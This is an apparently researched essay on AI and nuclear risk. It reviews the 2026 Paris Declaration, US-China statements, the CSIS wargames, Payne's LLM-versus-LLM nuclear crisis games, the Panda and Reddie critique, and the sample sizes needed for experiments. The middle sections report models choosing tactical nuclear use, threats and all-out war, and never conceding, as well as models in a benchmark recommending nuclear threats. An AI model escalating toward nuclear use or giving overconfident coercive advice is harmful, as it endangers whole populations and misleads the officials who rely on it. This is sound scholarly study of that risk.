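In Paris on November 9, 2026, several governments and AI companies made a political commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the Paris Call. The details are weaker, since the signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, whether between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". After three and a half years, it is thus still undecided what counts as an incident and who should receive the information. The clearest progress on companies' motives for staying silent is a promise of confidential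 channels for whistleblowers, which would help when a company prefers not to report.

The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, all of which were represented among the 2023 authors. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted ten companies and six countries, while the Dutch government lists nine companies and nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the list remains open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

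These absences matter more for a CBM than for a safety standard, which makes the signatories' models safer even if others stay out. A CBM meant to prevent misunderstanding between rivals does little unless the rivals join, and most of the signatory governments are already friendly with one another. The overlap with the workshop is also not evidence that the workshop influenced the text, which credits other initiatives, including commitments that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul.

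### Nuclear arms control and the US-China statement

The lab also studies nuclear arms control. Reddie wrote his 2019 doctoral thesis on the design of arms control agreements and compliance with them. According to the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance, the lab made arms control a major priority for 2023, with projects on how countries leave agreements and on what arms control with Russia and China could look like. The lab's October 2023 workshop, followed by the public event with Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart, was part of this effort. The institute announced a podcast series and a report on the discussions, with recommendations for training the next generation of arms control specialists. Members of the lab have also published on export controls for AI and on AI assurance, or ways to establish that a system is safe and works as intended.

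Reddie gave his own view of US-China cooperation to *Wired* in November 2023, when the two presidents were about to meet. He thought the shared benefit of containing AI weapons might overcome mistrust and pointed to "a long history of adversarial cooperation" on reducing risk. But he expected any agreement on military AI to be symbolic and non-binding because the two sides were so far apart.

A year later, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Reddie was right about the statement's form, since it is not binding and provides no way to check compliance. It is less clear that the statement is only symbolic. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that serious officials in both capitals had suspected the other side of giving AI control over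 nuclear launch, or a role close to it. China had also long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear posture. The statement served its purpose as a CBM if it made suspicion about AI even slightly less likely to drive planning.

Edelman attributes the statement to years of unofficial talks between experts, which continued when official contact had stopped, and to the quiet diplomacy that followed. This is the best evidence for the workshop's view that bringing rivals' experts together is useful, but it is only one participant-level success and doesn't show whether hotlines or watermarks would work.

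The pledge is also worded narrowly. In the same collection, Patricia Kim describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control, but its text covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still sort the warning data or recommend a response, and a leader with only a few minutes to decide may have control mainly in name if the system assigns high confidence to its output. Kim adds that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric.

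China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Donald Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) reported in May that the leaders had not discussed it in depth and that no further talks had taken place. By September, the column in Jewish World Review was referring to an "official dialogue", apparently between the two governments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests starting such talks with narrow technical problems, including models that help people build weapons, and having each side share its tools for dealing with them. This is similar to the workshop's proposal on datasets and evaluations.

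Meanwhile, New START, the last binding treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The US government wants a new agreement to include China. China has long resisted on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

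This makes CBMs more attractive, but it also means relying on them more than in the Cold War. From 1972 onward, Washington and Moscow usually had agreed limits on their long-range weapons as well as hotlines and naval rules. In 2026 they have no such limits, and a third large nuclear power is involved. On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable. The five recognized nuclear powers, including these three, have held a similar dialogue since 2010, but the Arms Control Association sees no tangible results from it on arms control or disarmament.

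## AI as a subject and as a player in wargames, 2025 to 2026

If Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control holds, people will still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they may be surrounded by AI systems when they do. Researchers can study this in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can observe how people behave in a crisis when AI is part of either side's military systems, or they can have AI models play the leaders and observe the models. The lab's experience is in games with human players, whereas the alarming headlines of 2026 came from games played only by AI models.

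### People facing a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an experiment with human players in early 2023, independently of the lab. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led Green State, which had a treaty with little Orange State and a nuclear-armed rival in Purple State. (The names resemble those in SIGNAL, but the game is different.)

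CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups with identical briefings, except that only one group knew how advanced Purple's AI was. Purple's moves were fixed in advance, so both groups faced the same escalation, from a territorial dispute to missile strikes on Orange and then a wide conventional attack that also hit Green's early-warning radars.

Knowing what Purple's AI could do had no detectable effect on players' strategy. Players with and without this knowledge mixed diplomacy with economic and military pressure, chose similar parts of Purple's military network to attack, and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. The only statistically significant difference came after the final attack, when players who did not know what the AI could do chose harsher conventional responses, while the others limited their strikes to leave Purple a way out.

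CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but a sample of 29 people is far too small to support that claim. With about 15 players in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive player could have swayed a whole group. This weakens all the results, including the significant one. The significant result is still worth following up, because confidence-building measures are supposed to reduce uncertainty about a rival's systems.

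Nobody in the CSIS games took advice from an AI system. To study the effects of such advice, *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recommends experimental wargames in which some players have an AI decision-support tool and others do not. Such a tool might correct human biases, but people might also trust it too readily, lose the habit of judging for themselves, or have less time to think because everything moves faster.

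The lab may be moving toward these questions. In October 2025 it announced its project with the Future of Life Institute on US and Chinese AI development and escalation. The institute's *2025 Grants* page lists only some of that year's awards, and none of those listed matches the project. No results appear to have come out by December 2026, and it is unclear whether the project will include an experimental wargame.

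### Payne's games between models

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran the best-known games between models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had LLMs play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all.

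In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it went, and a large enough lead won the game. Any action at the nuclear levels had a 5–15% risk of an accident that moved it one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but could not see that it was an accident.

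In every game, at least one side engaged in nuclear signaling, such as deploying weapons or announcing that it might use them, and in 95% of games both sides did. Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The models differed considerably, as the table shows. Each percentage in the table is a share of the 14 times a model played one of the sides.

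| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model that chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Accidents raised GPT-5.2's action to that level twice. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

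GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. However, the two sets used different scenarios, and in some of those with a deadline, the model's country or government faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

The 95% figure for tactical use may be too high. It covers every action from a limited nuclear strike upward, including two that are only threats, one to destroy cities and one to launch a final strike. A model could be counted without firing a weapon, or because an accident had turned its threat into a strike. Some of the instructions also pushed models toward nuclear use. In one scenario, they were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready.

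A bigger gap is that no people played the same game. Human players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL's control games. The two games are too different to compare 73% with 95% directly, but SIGNAL is a reminder that a high rate of nuclear use can come from a game's rules rather than from anything peculiar to machines.

### Panda and Reddie's reply

Reddie responded in an April 2026 commentary with Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) presents their own views, not findings by the lab. They call Payne's work thoughtful and its design innovative, but object to two conclusions that others drew from it: that AI in military decision systems will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation, and that models could transform wargaming by playing cheaply and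 at scale.

They argue that both misunderstand what wargames are for. A wargame puts people under pressure to study their judgment. Players bring knowledge and habits from their careers, and researchers learn from their decisions, their arguments and how they explain themselves afterward. A game between two LLMs produces data about LLMs, and treating that data as evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war is, they argue, a "category error".

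Panda and Reddie are also not surprised that the models escalated. Models learn from published text, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to stop a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about restraint, for the benefit of human leaders as well as models.

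They see better uses for LLMs in games that people play. A model could draft scenarios and prepare answers to the questions players are likely to ask. During the game, it could help players think through an adversary's options and help organizers judge whether an unusual move is plausible. Afterward, it could search hundreds of pages of debriefing notes for patterns.

### How well the reply holds up

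The objection works well against Payne's broader claims about strategy. For example, he finds that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, and he takes this as support for Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who developed the idea of an escalation ladder. But the game's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, so the result is weak evidence about models and even weaker evidence about governments.

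It works less well where a model advises a commander. The model's habits then help determine the advice the commander hears, and the armed forces need data about models before they buy one. Panda and Reddie accept that researchers can learn about models from such games, but they say little about what happens if officials rely on them.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models. No model recommended actual use in more than 1.9% of answers.

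These rates are lower than Payne's, but even a small risk per decision adds up over a long crisis. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, 92% of games would contain at least one.

The models' inconsistency may matter more to a military staff than their average behavior. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be sensible advice for a weak country with few other options, or it might reflect a stereotype, and the benchmark cannot show which.

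Panda and Reddie describe their explanation for the escalation as plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by training some copies of one model further on texts about threats and others on texts about restraint, then having them all play the same game. League and Dawson, who ran their own game between AI players, likewise argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the cause is unknown and that researchers should look for it.

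The evidence is mixed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent changed only the game's language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This would fit the theory if Japanese writing on nuclear weapons is more cautious, but the difference could also arise because a model's safety training works differently in different languages.

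Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), is harder to reconcile with Panda and Reddie's argument. Models chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions about international disputes, but in a civilian scenario with a similar gamble, they took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when they faced a loss. If the language of statecraft encouraged escalation by itself, the pattern should have been the reverse. The tasks were different from a nuclear crisis and simpler, so the results do not refute Panda and Reddie, but they suggest that the format of a game matters as well as the models' training data.

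Panda and Reddie also appear to have misread Payne on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. They credit him with the hypothesis that this training makes models prone to escalate, but he suggests that it may explain GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, and that a deadline can overcome that restraint.

Panda and Reddie's own proposals need the same scrutiny. They write that none of the uses they recommend requires a model to simulate human strategic judgment, but one of those uses, predicting how an adversary will respond, surely does. If training data has skewed the models toward threats, it could also skew the scenarios they write and their advice on whether a move is plausible. Goldblum and Reddie have warned that human umpires can steer a game, and a model that helps the umpire could do so less visibly. Using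 models to sort debriefing notes seems safer, because people can check the result against the notes.

### Is the danger overstated?

AI Frontiers' guest essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and funders pay too much attention to machines launching nuclear weapons. It holds that no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life, or follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, and that authoritarian rulers would be even less willing. There is also little military reason to hand the decision to AI. AI helps armed forces find and hit moving targets quickly, but nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

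The essay accepts that AI could contribute to war through arms racing, deception and miscalculation, and faster weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. Its main example of such a weapon is the hypersonic missile, which it says could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Reddie has long argued that policymakers exaggerate what these missiles can do. The essay also says that models in Payne's study reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but that figure is the share of games in which they did so, not the share of decisions.

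Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that, even if no one hands over control, current AI could amplify the blind spots in people's thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Jensen, in *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, adds that a model might misjudge an adversary's intentions or recommend coercion with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, agrees that the technology world is distracted by imaginary catastrophes, but considers the danger real and believes it has already arisen.

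The sceptics are probably right that leaders will not knowingly delegate a launch, but the essay treats a leader's judgment as separate from the advice that informs it. Even a president who never consults a model depends on staff, who may use one to decide which warnings to pass on and which options to present. Rautenbach cites reports that Israeli officers sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. The reports come from six unnamed officers, remain largely unverified and concern conventional strikes, so they are weak evidence about nuclear decisions, but they show why requiring a person to approve each strike may not be enough.

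### How many officials would an experiment need?

An experimental wargame could test whether AI advice changes what experienced people do. Half the games would give players an AI adviser and half would not. The difficulty is the number of games. Suppose that players without the adviser used nuclear weapons in 73% of games, as in SIGNAL, and that researchers wanted to detect a rise to 83%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the lab. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of games needed in each group is approximately:

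n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.1411) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 265

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The two groups together would need about 530 games, or 1,590 seats in a three-player game like SIGNAL. The 29 experienced players in the CSIS study could have filled nine such games. Detecting an effect twice as large, a rise from 73% to 93%, would still take about 50 games per group, or about 300 seats in total.

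AI players are attractive largely because, as Payne points out, they can play thousands of games. But if models replaced the officials, the experiment would measure how AI advice affects other models.

Researchers could get more information from each official by recording how far players escalate in every round, instead of only whether a game goes nuclear, or by having each official play several times. Repeat games add less information than games with new players, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Researchers could also run the main experiment with ordinary players and use a small group of officials as a check, but a small group would reveal only a very large difference. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between an adviser's effect on officials and its effect on other players would require roughly 530 games in each of four groups.
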